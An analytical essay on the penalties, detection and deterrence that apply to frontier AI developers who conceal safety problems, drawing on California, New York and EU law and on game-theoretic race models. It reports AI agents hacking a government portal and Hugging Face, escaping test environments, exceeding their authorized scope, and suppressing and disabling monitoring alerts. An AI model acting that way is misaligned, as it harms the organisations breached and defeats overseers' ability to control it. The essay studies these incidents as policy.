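An amendment to New York's RAISE Act cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York Law Journal (2025) described the remaining stakes as "modest" and reported that the governor had pushed for lower penalties. Victims cannot sue under the act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

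Article 101 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for an intentional or negligent infringement. The Commission can impose the same fine on a provider that gives it misleading information or refuses access to a model it wants to evaluate.

The table compares these caps with the size of the companies. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion. Axios put OpenAI's near $70 billion in September, also citing unnamed sources. Reuters put OpenAI's valuation at $852 billion in March. Figures marked with an asterisk are unaudited. Annualized revenue extrapolates recent sales to a full year.

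| Maximum penalty | Share of revenue at the $500 million threshold | Share of Anthropic's revenue ($65 billion*) | Share of OpenAI's revenue ($70 billion*) | Share of OpenAI's valuation ($852 billion*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: $1 million | 0.2% | 0.0015% | 0.0014% | 0.0001% |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation: $3 million | 0.6% | 0.005% | 0.004% | 0.0004% |
| EU AI Act: 3% of turnover or €15 million | about 3.5% | 3% | 3% | 0.25% |

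At $70 billion a year, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. The revenue figure is uncertain, but halving it would only lengthen the interval to about 15 minutes.

The European cap is roughly 2,000 times California's for a company of this size. But the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year's turnover, so it is a smaller share of current sales for a company that is growing quickly. If a developer's revenue has tripled since then, the maximum fine is 1% of its current sales.

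### Fraud, consumer and securities law

Misleading customers or investors was illegal before any of these laws existed. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation under its consumer law, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

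Those sums look smaller than SB 53's cap but can add up to far more, because a court may count each misled customer or misleading document as a separate violation. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of more than 240,000 violations. If a false safety claim reached a million customers, the theoretical maximum at $2,500 each would be $2.5 billion, though a judge could award much less.

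Consumer law works best against false statements, so a developer that never promised anything about a hazard is harder to hold liable. SB 53 helps by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks that the state can later compare with their conduct.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive practices, but it generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It must obtain an order against the company, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, which does not mean that any of them broke the law.

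Securities law bans private as well as listed companies from telling investors important falsehoods or half-truths. The Securities and Exchange Commission used it in 2018 against the blood-testing company Theranos, which had deceived investors about what its machines could do. A developer that raises billions of dollars while misdescribing a known technical problem could face a similar case. But the law protects investors, so it covers a hazard to outsiders only if investors would care about it.

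SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 101 do not provide for fines on individual executives, so they barely change a manager's personal incentives. Older laws can make executives personally liable. Florida's suit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant alongside five corporate entities. The state accuses them of "concealing serious risks, suppressing internal safety warnings", according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The allegations concern ChatGPT's effects on its users, and the state still has to prove them.

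SB 53 makes it harder for executives and directors to claim in a fraud case that they did not know about a problem. Large developers must give the employees responsible for safety risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. Every quarter, they must report those concerns and the company's response to officers and directors, except anyone accused in them. SB 53 itself would not punish a director for ignoring such a report.

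### How a regulator could find out

Employees are the most likely source of facts that exist only inside a company. SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the Attorney General or a federal authority. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

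These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices a problem must rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 also offers whistleblowers no reward, and a share of its penalties would be worth little. The engineer in the earlier example would lose $2 million by reporting, while a 5% chance of receiving a tenth of a $1 million fine would be worth $5,000.

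Outside evaluators can find a dangerous capability that a company has not disclosed, but SB 53 does not require developers to hire any. It does require large developers to describe how they use third parties and how far those parties were involved in assessing each new model. The European Commission can go further by demanding access to a model and testing it. New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that will evaluate large developers and have authority to make rules.

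Anyone can also compare what a company promised with what it published. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publish, including for the danger of losing control of a model. If the accusation is right, each missing document could cost OpenAI up to $1 million. This check takes little effort, but it detects only missing documents, not bad results left out of published ones.

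Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are exempt from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that does not name companies. Confidentiality may make developers more candid, since a report will not immediately reach competitors or plaintiffs' lawyers. It also prevents journalists, investors and rival researchers from noticing that a report is missing.

Two of OpenAI's incidents show how much detection depends on chance. Hugging Face noticed the July attack and told OpenAI, which says it had not known about it until then. The victim of an earlier breach did not notice it.

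### The Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from a government health institute, it hacked into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which publishes statistics on Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

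OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

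OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company should have told those affected much sooner but had wanted to understand the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By the time of the hearing, the company had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites.

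Based on its own review, OpenAI says the agent reached no patient records or personal information. The government is still considering whether the breach broke Australian law.

It is also unclear whether the delay was concealment in the strict sense, which requires a duty to disclose. Australia is only considering a mandatory reporting rule for AI-related cyber incidents. Had California's 15-day deadline applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have missed it by 14 days. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August. But the breach injured nobody, so it probably would not have counted as a critical safety incident in California.

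OpenAI's decision to report the breach is evidence that it did not plan to hide it permanently. If Kwon was right, the breach was unlikely to be detected without a report. Reporting it led to a public apology, an inquiry and the prime minister's anger. OpenAI may have acted from principle, or it may have thought that an employee or another investigation would eventually expose the breach. The records include the timing of the company's actions but no reason for the delay.

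Finding such incidents is expensive. OpenAI told the inquiry it had informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for more. Every two days, the search costs as much as SB 53's maximum fine. A company that cared only about money would rather not look, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when it discovers an incident.

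### California's case against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September. He sued on 16 November 2026. The state's two claims are that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a considerable number of people. The opening of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites those laws and not SB 53.

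Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control, but ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped. He also alleges that the company obstructed his investigation. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. It allegedly answered the subpoenas with only blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

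OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified. Its spokesperson said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep sharing information with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

| Matter | What critics or authorities allege | What OpenAI has admitted | What others have established |
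|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | OpenAI missed or ignored warnings and misled the public about its safeguards | Its agents escaped a test environment and broke in | The break-in, which Hugging Face detected |
| Other losses of control | OpenAI is withholding details from the state | More than 80 during testing, according to the complaint | Nothing on the total, which is the company's own count |
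| Medicare portal | The disclosure came far too late, and the breach may have been illegal | The breach and the late notice | The vulnerability, and the dates in the released documents |

The court has not ruled on any of this. The 80 incidents were not all attacks on other organizations, and the state has not shown that SB 53 required OpenAI to report any of them.

According to Bonta, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This would fall under the law's fourth category if an agent did it deceptively, outside a test, and in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI would then have had 15 days from discovery to tell the Office of Emergency Services. Those reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

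News reports up to early December 2026 mention no fine under SB 53. New York's law has not yet taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026. The absence of fines is therefore weak evidence of how often developers have broken the rules.

### The defence of low caps

Defenders of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, both transparency laws, can reasonably argue that a new law about a poorly understood technology should start with small penalties. Nobody yet knows which incidents deserve a report or what a good risk assessment looks like. A developer might make an honest mistake about either, and a fine in the billions over a disputed definition would punish the wrong thing. California's legislature also wrote that it wanted to balance the technology's benefits against its risks.

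A small fine can be enough when a developer gains little by withholding information. A developer with nothing embarrassing to report saves only some staff time by filing late, and a $1 million fine easily outweighs that. The fine is too small when the withheld fact would delay a release or drive away customers, because the gain from hiding it can be thousands of times larger.

A higher penalty might also make the published frameworks less useful. SB 53 punishes large developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise little. A $1 billion penalty for each broken promise would strengthen that reason. A regulator could avoid this problem by setting minimum contents for the frameworks, or by reserving the higher penalty for lies and hidden incidents.

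The caps apply to each violation. If all 80 of OpenAI's losses of control had been reportable and the company had reported none, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million, or about ten hours of its revenue. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. Several misleading documents about one hazard might count separately, but a company that hides one serious fact may commit only one violation.

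The flat cap is weakest against delay. Once a developer misses the deadline, another month of silence does not necessarily raise the maximum penalty, though a court could treat the longer delay as more severe. A daily penalty would keep growing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require reports within 15 days and allow penalties of up to $2 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A report 14 days late could therefore cost a company up to $28 million. But the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company does not offer to others, so it would probably not have covered the Hugging Face attack.

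Congress could also weaken the state laws. As introduced, another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers to report incidents or undergo outside audits. One of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November to let more protective state laws stand, but had not released the revised text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

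## What penalties would deter frontier AI developers

The size of the fine needed to deter a developer depends first on what the developer gains by hiding a particular fact. The fines in the new AI laws look tiny beside the largest developers' revenue, but that comparison doesn't show how large they would have to be.

### What a developer gains by hiding a fact

A company's gain from hiding a fact is the difference between what it would be worth if it hid the fact and what it would be worth if it disclosed it. The company's full valuation overstates this gain, because a company that discloses a fact usually keeps most of its value.

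Suppose tests show that a new model sometimes disables its developer's monitoring, and fixing this would delay the release by a month. If no rival is close, disclosure costs the developer about a month of sales. If a rival is about to release a similar model, the developer may also permanently lose customers and some of its chance of leading the market. A developer gains almost nothing by hiding a fault that takes an afternoon to fix, however much the company is worth.

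### A hypothetical fine

A hypothetical developer will be worth $850 billion if it remains a market leader and nothing if it doesn't. Hiding a test result lets it avoid a delay, which raises its chance of remaining a leader by one percentage point. The expected gain is 1% of $850 billion, or $8.5 billion.

If the company keeps that gain even when caught, the fine must exceed the gain divided by the chance of detection. That threshold is $85 billion if the chance is 10%, $28 billion if 30% and $9.4 billion if 90%.

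A fine of 3% of turnover, the maximum under the EU's AI Act, would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion of turnover. This is too little to deter concealment even if detection is certain, because the fine would have to be 21% of turnover to match the gain. If the chance of detection is 10%, it would have to be more than 200%.

The European maximum can be much lower in practice, because the Commission bases it on the previous year's turnover. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), so its maximum fine in 2026 is about $138 million. By the end of October its annualized revenue had reached $81 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*, and at that rate it takes in $138 million in about 15 hours.

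The hypothetical company is worth about as much as OpenAI was in March 2026. By November, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). At that valuation, a 1% gain in value is worth $12.5 billion, and the fine needed to deter concealment with a 10% chance of detection rises to $125 billion.

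The one-point figure is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against a published model of the AI race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of a catastrophe. In the main version, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds of winning against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three were level.

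By the same formula, a lab's chance of winning drops from 33.3% to 31.7% if it falls one month behind two level rivals. Gan assumed the winner takes half of the labs' combined final value and all surviving labs, including the winner, split the rest equally. If each lab is worth $850 billion before the race is decided, the winner ends up with $1.7 trillion and each loser with $425 billion. A month's delay then costs a lab about $21 billion, so the fine needed for deterrence at a 10% chance of detection is about $210 billion.

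This estimate is fragile because nobody has measured how much a head start is worth. Gan chose the value that would lead labs to spend half their computing power on research despite a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the assumed chance is 25%, a much weaker reward for speed explains the same behaviour. A month's delay then costs the $850 billion lab only about $2.8 billion, and the fine needed falls to $28 billion. The invented $8.5 billion lies between the two estimates of what a month's delay costs, and even the lower estimate is more than twice the $1.2 billion fine.

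### Why winner-take-all competition makes fines weaker

A fine works only if the company can still pay it. In the invented example the company is worth nothing if it loses its position, so the authorities can collect only from a company that stays on top. If c is the chance that the company, having concealed the fact, is still a leader when the fine arrives, then the break-even fine is

F = G / (p × c)

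where G is the gain from concealment and p the chance of detection. The table gives the fine needed to deter the same one-point gain by companies with different prospects.

| Chance of remaining a leader, without and with concealment | Fine needed at p = 10% | Fine needed at p = 30% | Fine needed at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 91% | $93 billion | $31 billion | $10 billion |
| 50% and 51% | $167 billion | $56 billion | $19 billion |
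| 10% and 11% | $773 billion | $258 billion | $86 billion |

The struggling company gains as much from the extra point as the front-runner does, but it expects to be bankrupt before the authorities can collect a fine. At a 10% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter the struggling company is about eight times the fine needed to deter the front-runner, and would take nearly everything the struggling company would own if it won.

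If the company's chance of staying on top were only 6% with concealment, the required fine would be $1.4 trillion, more than the company could pay. The ability-to-pay limit, pW, applies here again, and W is zero for a company that has lost. A higher valuation doesn't help, because it raises the value of the extra percentage point and the largest possible fine in the same proportion.

Real markets are less extreme than this. In Gan's model, a loser keeps a quarter of what the winner gets. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models rivalry between countries. It gives the winner a payoff of 1 and the loser 1 minus the winner's advantage, which can range from 0 to 1. A loser therefore has 80% of the winner's payoff to protect if the advantage is 0.2, but only 10% if it is 0.9.

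*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with human players that supports the same conclusion. In each round, two players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half. The player who had gone furthest at the end won 100 units of experimental money. Unsafe development carried a risk of a setback, but only for a player who won or tied. Falling behind pushed players towards unsafe development. A player who expects to lose has no reason to fear a setback that affects only winners, just as a company that expects to fail has no reason to fear a fine that only surviving companies can pay. However, players with small sums at stake may not behave like boards of directors.

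Adding rivals can also increase the pressure not to delay. In Gan's model, a lab accepts another month of delay only if it cuts the cumulative shared hazard by at least 5.0% when there are two labs, 8.3% when there are three, and 10.6% when there are four. Labs acting together under a common rule would accept the same delay for a cut of 0.25%.

Authorities can partly avoid the collection problem by acting quickly. A fine collected while investors still value the company highly costs its owners money whether or not the company later wins the AI race. In DuPont's case, the payments came decades after the decision. An AI developer that expects even a three-year delay may reasonably think the race will be over by then.

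### A high valuation is also more to lose

Defenders of light penalties can argue that a company worth $850 billion already has a strong reason to protect its reputation. If the discovery of a hidden hazard cut its value by 10%, its owners would lose $85 billion without any fine, which is enough to deter the one-point gain at a 10% chance of detection. Volkswagen's shareholders have suffered a fall of that size.

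An AI developer's customers may also be able to leave faster than a carmaker's. Grandhi (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO puts mission-first capitalism to the test* that customers spending more than $100,000 a year provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that many customers have no long-term contract. A developer that hid a fault in its customers' systems could lose much of its revenue from large customers within weeks.

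This argument is weaker for hazards to outsiders, which seem to do little damage to a company's reputation. A customer may not care that a model helped a stranger attack a hospital if it still writes good code. Investors might care if they expected lawsuits, but the deterrent would then be the legal penalty.

Developers held back in 2026 without being fined. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September, Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Anthropic cut off customers who had broken its policies. Grandhi reports that these customers had provided 5% to 7% of its revenue from January to September, which is roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

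The decisions to pause may have been expensive. In Gan's model, falling two weeks behind would cost an $850 billion lab between $1.4 billion and $11 billion, depending on the assumed danger. Managers who cared only about winning would have been reluctant to give that up, so the pauses are evidence that these companies care about more than winning.

OpenAI's decisions to pause training and to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra are limited evidence about concealment. OpenAI paused training after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but by then Hugging Face had made the attack public and OpenAI faced close scrutiny. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because OpenAI's own tests found the problem. But a model that exceeds its instructions is also hard to sell, so the company may have given up less than it seems. Neither case shows what a developer would do with a fact that was damaging, profitable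 to hide and unlikely to come out.

### What each proposal would have to achieve

Proposals for deterring AI developers would raise the penalty, raise the chance of detection or reduce the gain. The table shows what each would take to deter the invented company, which stands to gain $8.5 billion. The chance of detection is 10% unless the table gives another figure.

| Proposal | What it changes | What would deter the gain |
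|---|---|---|
| 3% of turnover | Penalty | Turnover of $2.8 trillion |
| 10% of training cost | Penalty | A training bill of $850 billion |
| Punitive damages of nine times compensation | Penalty | $8.5 billion of proven harm |
| Equity fine | Penalty | New shares amounting to 10% of the company |
| Personal liability | The manager's own penalty | A $4.25 billion loss for an executive who owns 1% of the company and has a 2% chance of punishment |
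| Whistleblower rewards | Detection | A 30% chance of detection and a $28 billion fine |
| Embedded evaluators | Detection | A 90% chance of detection and a $9.4 billion fine |
| Coordinated slowdown | Gain | A gain below $120 million, if the fine is $1.2 billion |

### Larger payments

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have linked fines to the cost of training. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) allowed fines of up to 10% of the market price of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A regulator can estimate that price without proving what the company gained. This method also allows a large fine against a young developer that has spent heavily on training but has little revenue, whereas a fine based on turnover would be small.

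The fines would still have been small. Grandhi reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, including $2.4 billion to serve paying customers. Even if the remaining $6.5 billion had all gone into training a single model, the maximum fine would have been $650 million for a first violation and just under $2 billion for a later one. The bill also allowed these fines only when a violation caused harm or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that hid a worrying test result might have escaped them if nothing had yet gone wrong. The cap would also have fallen as training became cheaper, even if the models were just as dangerous.

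SB 1047 also let the Attorney General seek damages, including punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2003 that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. At that ratio, compensation and punitive damages together come to ten times the harm, which is the right multiple for a harm-based penalty when the chance of detection is 10%. But these damages depend on harm having occurred. If a hidden flaw has caused $50 million of harm so far, a court could normally award at most about $500 million, even if hiding the flaw was worth billions.

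Equity fines suit AI developers because most of their value lies in future profits. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the time of its prospectus, but it had nearly $266 billion of fixed or minimum commitments to buy computing power, according to Grandhi. An $85 billion cash fine might have endangered contracts the company needs to operate, but an equity fine would not have.

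Anthropic's stock-market debut in late 2026 also removed a practical difficulty by giving its shares a market price. It sold $81.3 billion of shares in the offering, so investors can evidently buy shares on about the scale that the example requires. Coffee hoped that the threat of a takeover would worry managers, but this would not work well at Anthropic. Its seven co-founders hold shares with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, so a victims' fund with 10% of the stock could not help a hostile buyer take control. The founders would still lose money as their own shares fell.

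### Bans on deployment

A suspension penalizes a developer in lost time, which is useful when nobody can say what a lead is worth. Suppose hiding a fact keeps a lab from falling one month behind two evenly matched rivals, and the authorities have a 10% chance of catching it and suspending its work. Under Gan's formula, the suspension has to last about 12 months to make concealment unprofitable. If a head start matters much less, as in the version with a 25% chance of catastrophe, it has to last about 10 months. The dollar cost of a month's delay differs nearly eightfold between the two versions, but the required suspension hardly changes because hiding the fact saves the lab time and the suspension takes time away. At a 30% chance of detection, three and a half months is enough.

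This calculation assumes that the suspension stops the developer's research. If the ban covered only public release, the developer could keep using the model internally to build the next one, so it might lose revenue without losing its lead. A regulator would therefore also have to restrict training and internal use, and would need a way to check compliance.

A year without sales would also hurt customers. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, and many businesses rely on its products. The company also made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter, so a year-long suspension could ruin it, and officials might never dare to order one. A shorter suspension would be a more credible threat, but it would deter companies only if detection were much more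 likely.

### Personal liability

Executives at AI developers can have far more at stake than the managers in the earlier examples. An executive who owns 1% of the $850 billion company gains an expected $85 million if concealment raises the company's chance of remaining a leader by one percentage point. A fine or a lost bonus of a few million dollars would be trivial by comparison.

An executive can serve a prison sentence even if the company has collapsed, which gives prison an advantage over every payment in the table. The threat of prison can therefore deter the managers of a losing developer when fines on the company cannot. Prosecutors would still have to prove who knew what.

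SB 1047 would have helped with that proof. Every year, the chief technology officer or a more senior officer would have had to sign a statement assessing the harm a model could cause and describing the materials the signer had reviewed. An officer who signed a false statement could hardly claim never to have considered the subject. But the bill listed no separate penalty for such an officer.

Now that Anthropic is listed, its top executives must certify its reports to investors, but such documents can describe hazards in very general terms. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced systems could produce outputs that "could be interpreted as coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Investors learn from such a warning that a risk exists, but a regulator needs to know which model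 did what, and when.

### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Embedded evaluators are outside specialists who work inside a developer and see its models and test results before the public does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company in September 2026 to accepting them, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could raise the chance of detection more than any other proposal here, because most of the relevant facts stay inside the company.

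The main difficulty would be keeping evaluators independent. An evaluator who depends on the developer for access, payment or a future job may stay as quiet as the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator. SB 1047 would have required annual independent audits, but an auditor who broke its rules intentionally or recklessly faced a fine of $50,000 for a first violation and at most $10 million for a group of related ones. A developer with $8.5 billion at stake could easily reward an auditor's silence with more than that.

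Evaluators also need someone outside the company to report to. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits each to having an external auditor or evaluator. Gan points out that it sets no penalties and does not require companies to publish audit results. An evaluator who finds a hidden fact and tells only the company does not make punishment more likely. Even if evaluators found every hidden fact, a $1.2 billion fine would not deter a company that stood to gain $8.5 billion.

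Whistleblower rewards would give employees a reason to report what evaluators miss. SB 1047 would have protected employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers from retaliation, but it did not offer them money. Many employees of AI developers own shares and would lose money if their report succeeded, so rewards paid as a percentage of the fine work only if fines are large. Suppose an engineer would give up $50 million in shares and future pay by reporting, and thinks there is a 5% chance that the report will lead to a fine. A reward of 10% of the fine is worth the risk only if the fine exceeds $10 billion.

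A reward scheme for employees who report AI developers also poses a security problem. An employee who wants to prove that a model can help build a weapon may have to copy evidence that would be dangerous if it leaked. The scheme would need a secure government office that can receive such material, with staff who can judge whether it is genuine.

### Coordinated slowdowns

The remaining approach is to make concealment less profitable. In Gan's model, only the gap between labs affects the odds of winning, so delaying every lab equally doesn't change any lab's chances. Suppose that disclosing a hazard delayed every lab by a month, not just the lab that reported it. At Gan's discount rate, a reporting lab worth $850 billion would still lose about $2.1 billion from receiving its profits a month later, but it would avoid the $21 billion loss from falling behind. At a 10% chance of detection, the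 fine needed to deter concealment would fall from about $230 billion to $21 billion.

A common delay could be unfair, since a careless lab's problem would hold up a careful one. It would also give every lab a reason to hope that its rivals stay quiet about problems. Carmakers have colluded over emissions, and labs may also collude if they all benefit from silence.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that it would be better for the world but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve (quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

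Fudenberg and Koh explain part of the difficulty with a model of two firms. Each firm's progress raises its own profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Once the risk is high enough, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If they find out too slowly, racing forever can become self-enforcing, because a firm that stops cannot count on its rival to stop in time.

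Faster detection does not always help in this model. If firms are unsure whether their rival is rational, somewhat faster detection can tempt each of them to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Stopping first becomes worthwhile again only when detection is faster still. An agreement to slow down therefore depends on good detection as much as a fine does. Labs would also have a new fact to hide, because a lab that secretly kept going while others paused would gain the lead that the agreement was meant to remove.

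When one of the three labs in the main version of Gan's model slows to the pace that would suit all of them, its rivals cut their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The reduction in catastrophe risk is 27% of what it would be if all three slowed. Agreements among competitors may also break antitrust law unless the government permits them. Gan suggests treating standards for pace and safety differently from agreements on prices or output.

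### Whether heavy penalties would discourage testing

A developer can avoid penalties for hiding a bad test result by not running the test. Arlen describes this problem in companies that prefer not to monitor themselves, and it could be serious for AI because developers choose most of their own tests.

Suppose a test has a 20% chance of revealing a dangerous capability, and disclosing it would cost the developer $8.5 billion. If fines are heavy enough to rule out concealment, running the test costs $1.7 billion on average. A developer that cares only about money will skip the test unless skipping it also costs something. With light fines, the same developer would run the test and hide a bad result. The regulator learns nothing in either case, but a developer that has run the test knows about the danger and may quietly fix it. On this reasoning, a heavy penalty for concealment alone could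 leave everybody less safe.

Liability for accidents gives developers a reason to test for dangerous capabilities. If an undetected dangerous capability has a 10% chance of causing an accident that costs the developer $100 billion, skipping the test costs $2 billion on average, more than the $1.7 billion cost of running it. But this incentive is weakest for developers who expect to lose the race, because they could not pay for the accident.

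A more reliable remedy is to require tests and fine developers that skip them. This fine can be far smaller than the fine for hiding a result, because a missing test is easy to notice. If the chance of detection is 90%, any fine above $1.9 billion makes running the test cheaper than skipping it. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess a model's dangers before releasing it and to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

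A developer could still satisfy the duty with a weak test that it expects the model to pass. Regulators could reduce this risk by setting the test themselves or letting embedded evaluators choose it.

Lawmakers would also have to decide what to punish. If every loss of control during testing, such as those in California's complaint against OpenAI, carried a heavy fine, developers would have good reason to test less and to define a loss of control narrowly. If developers were fined only for failing to report a loss of control on time, they could test as often as they liked and avoid fines by reporting what they found. They would still bear the commercial cost of each report, which can be much larger than the fine.
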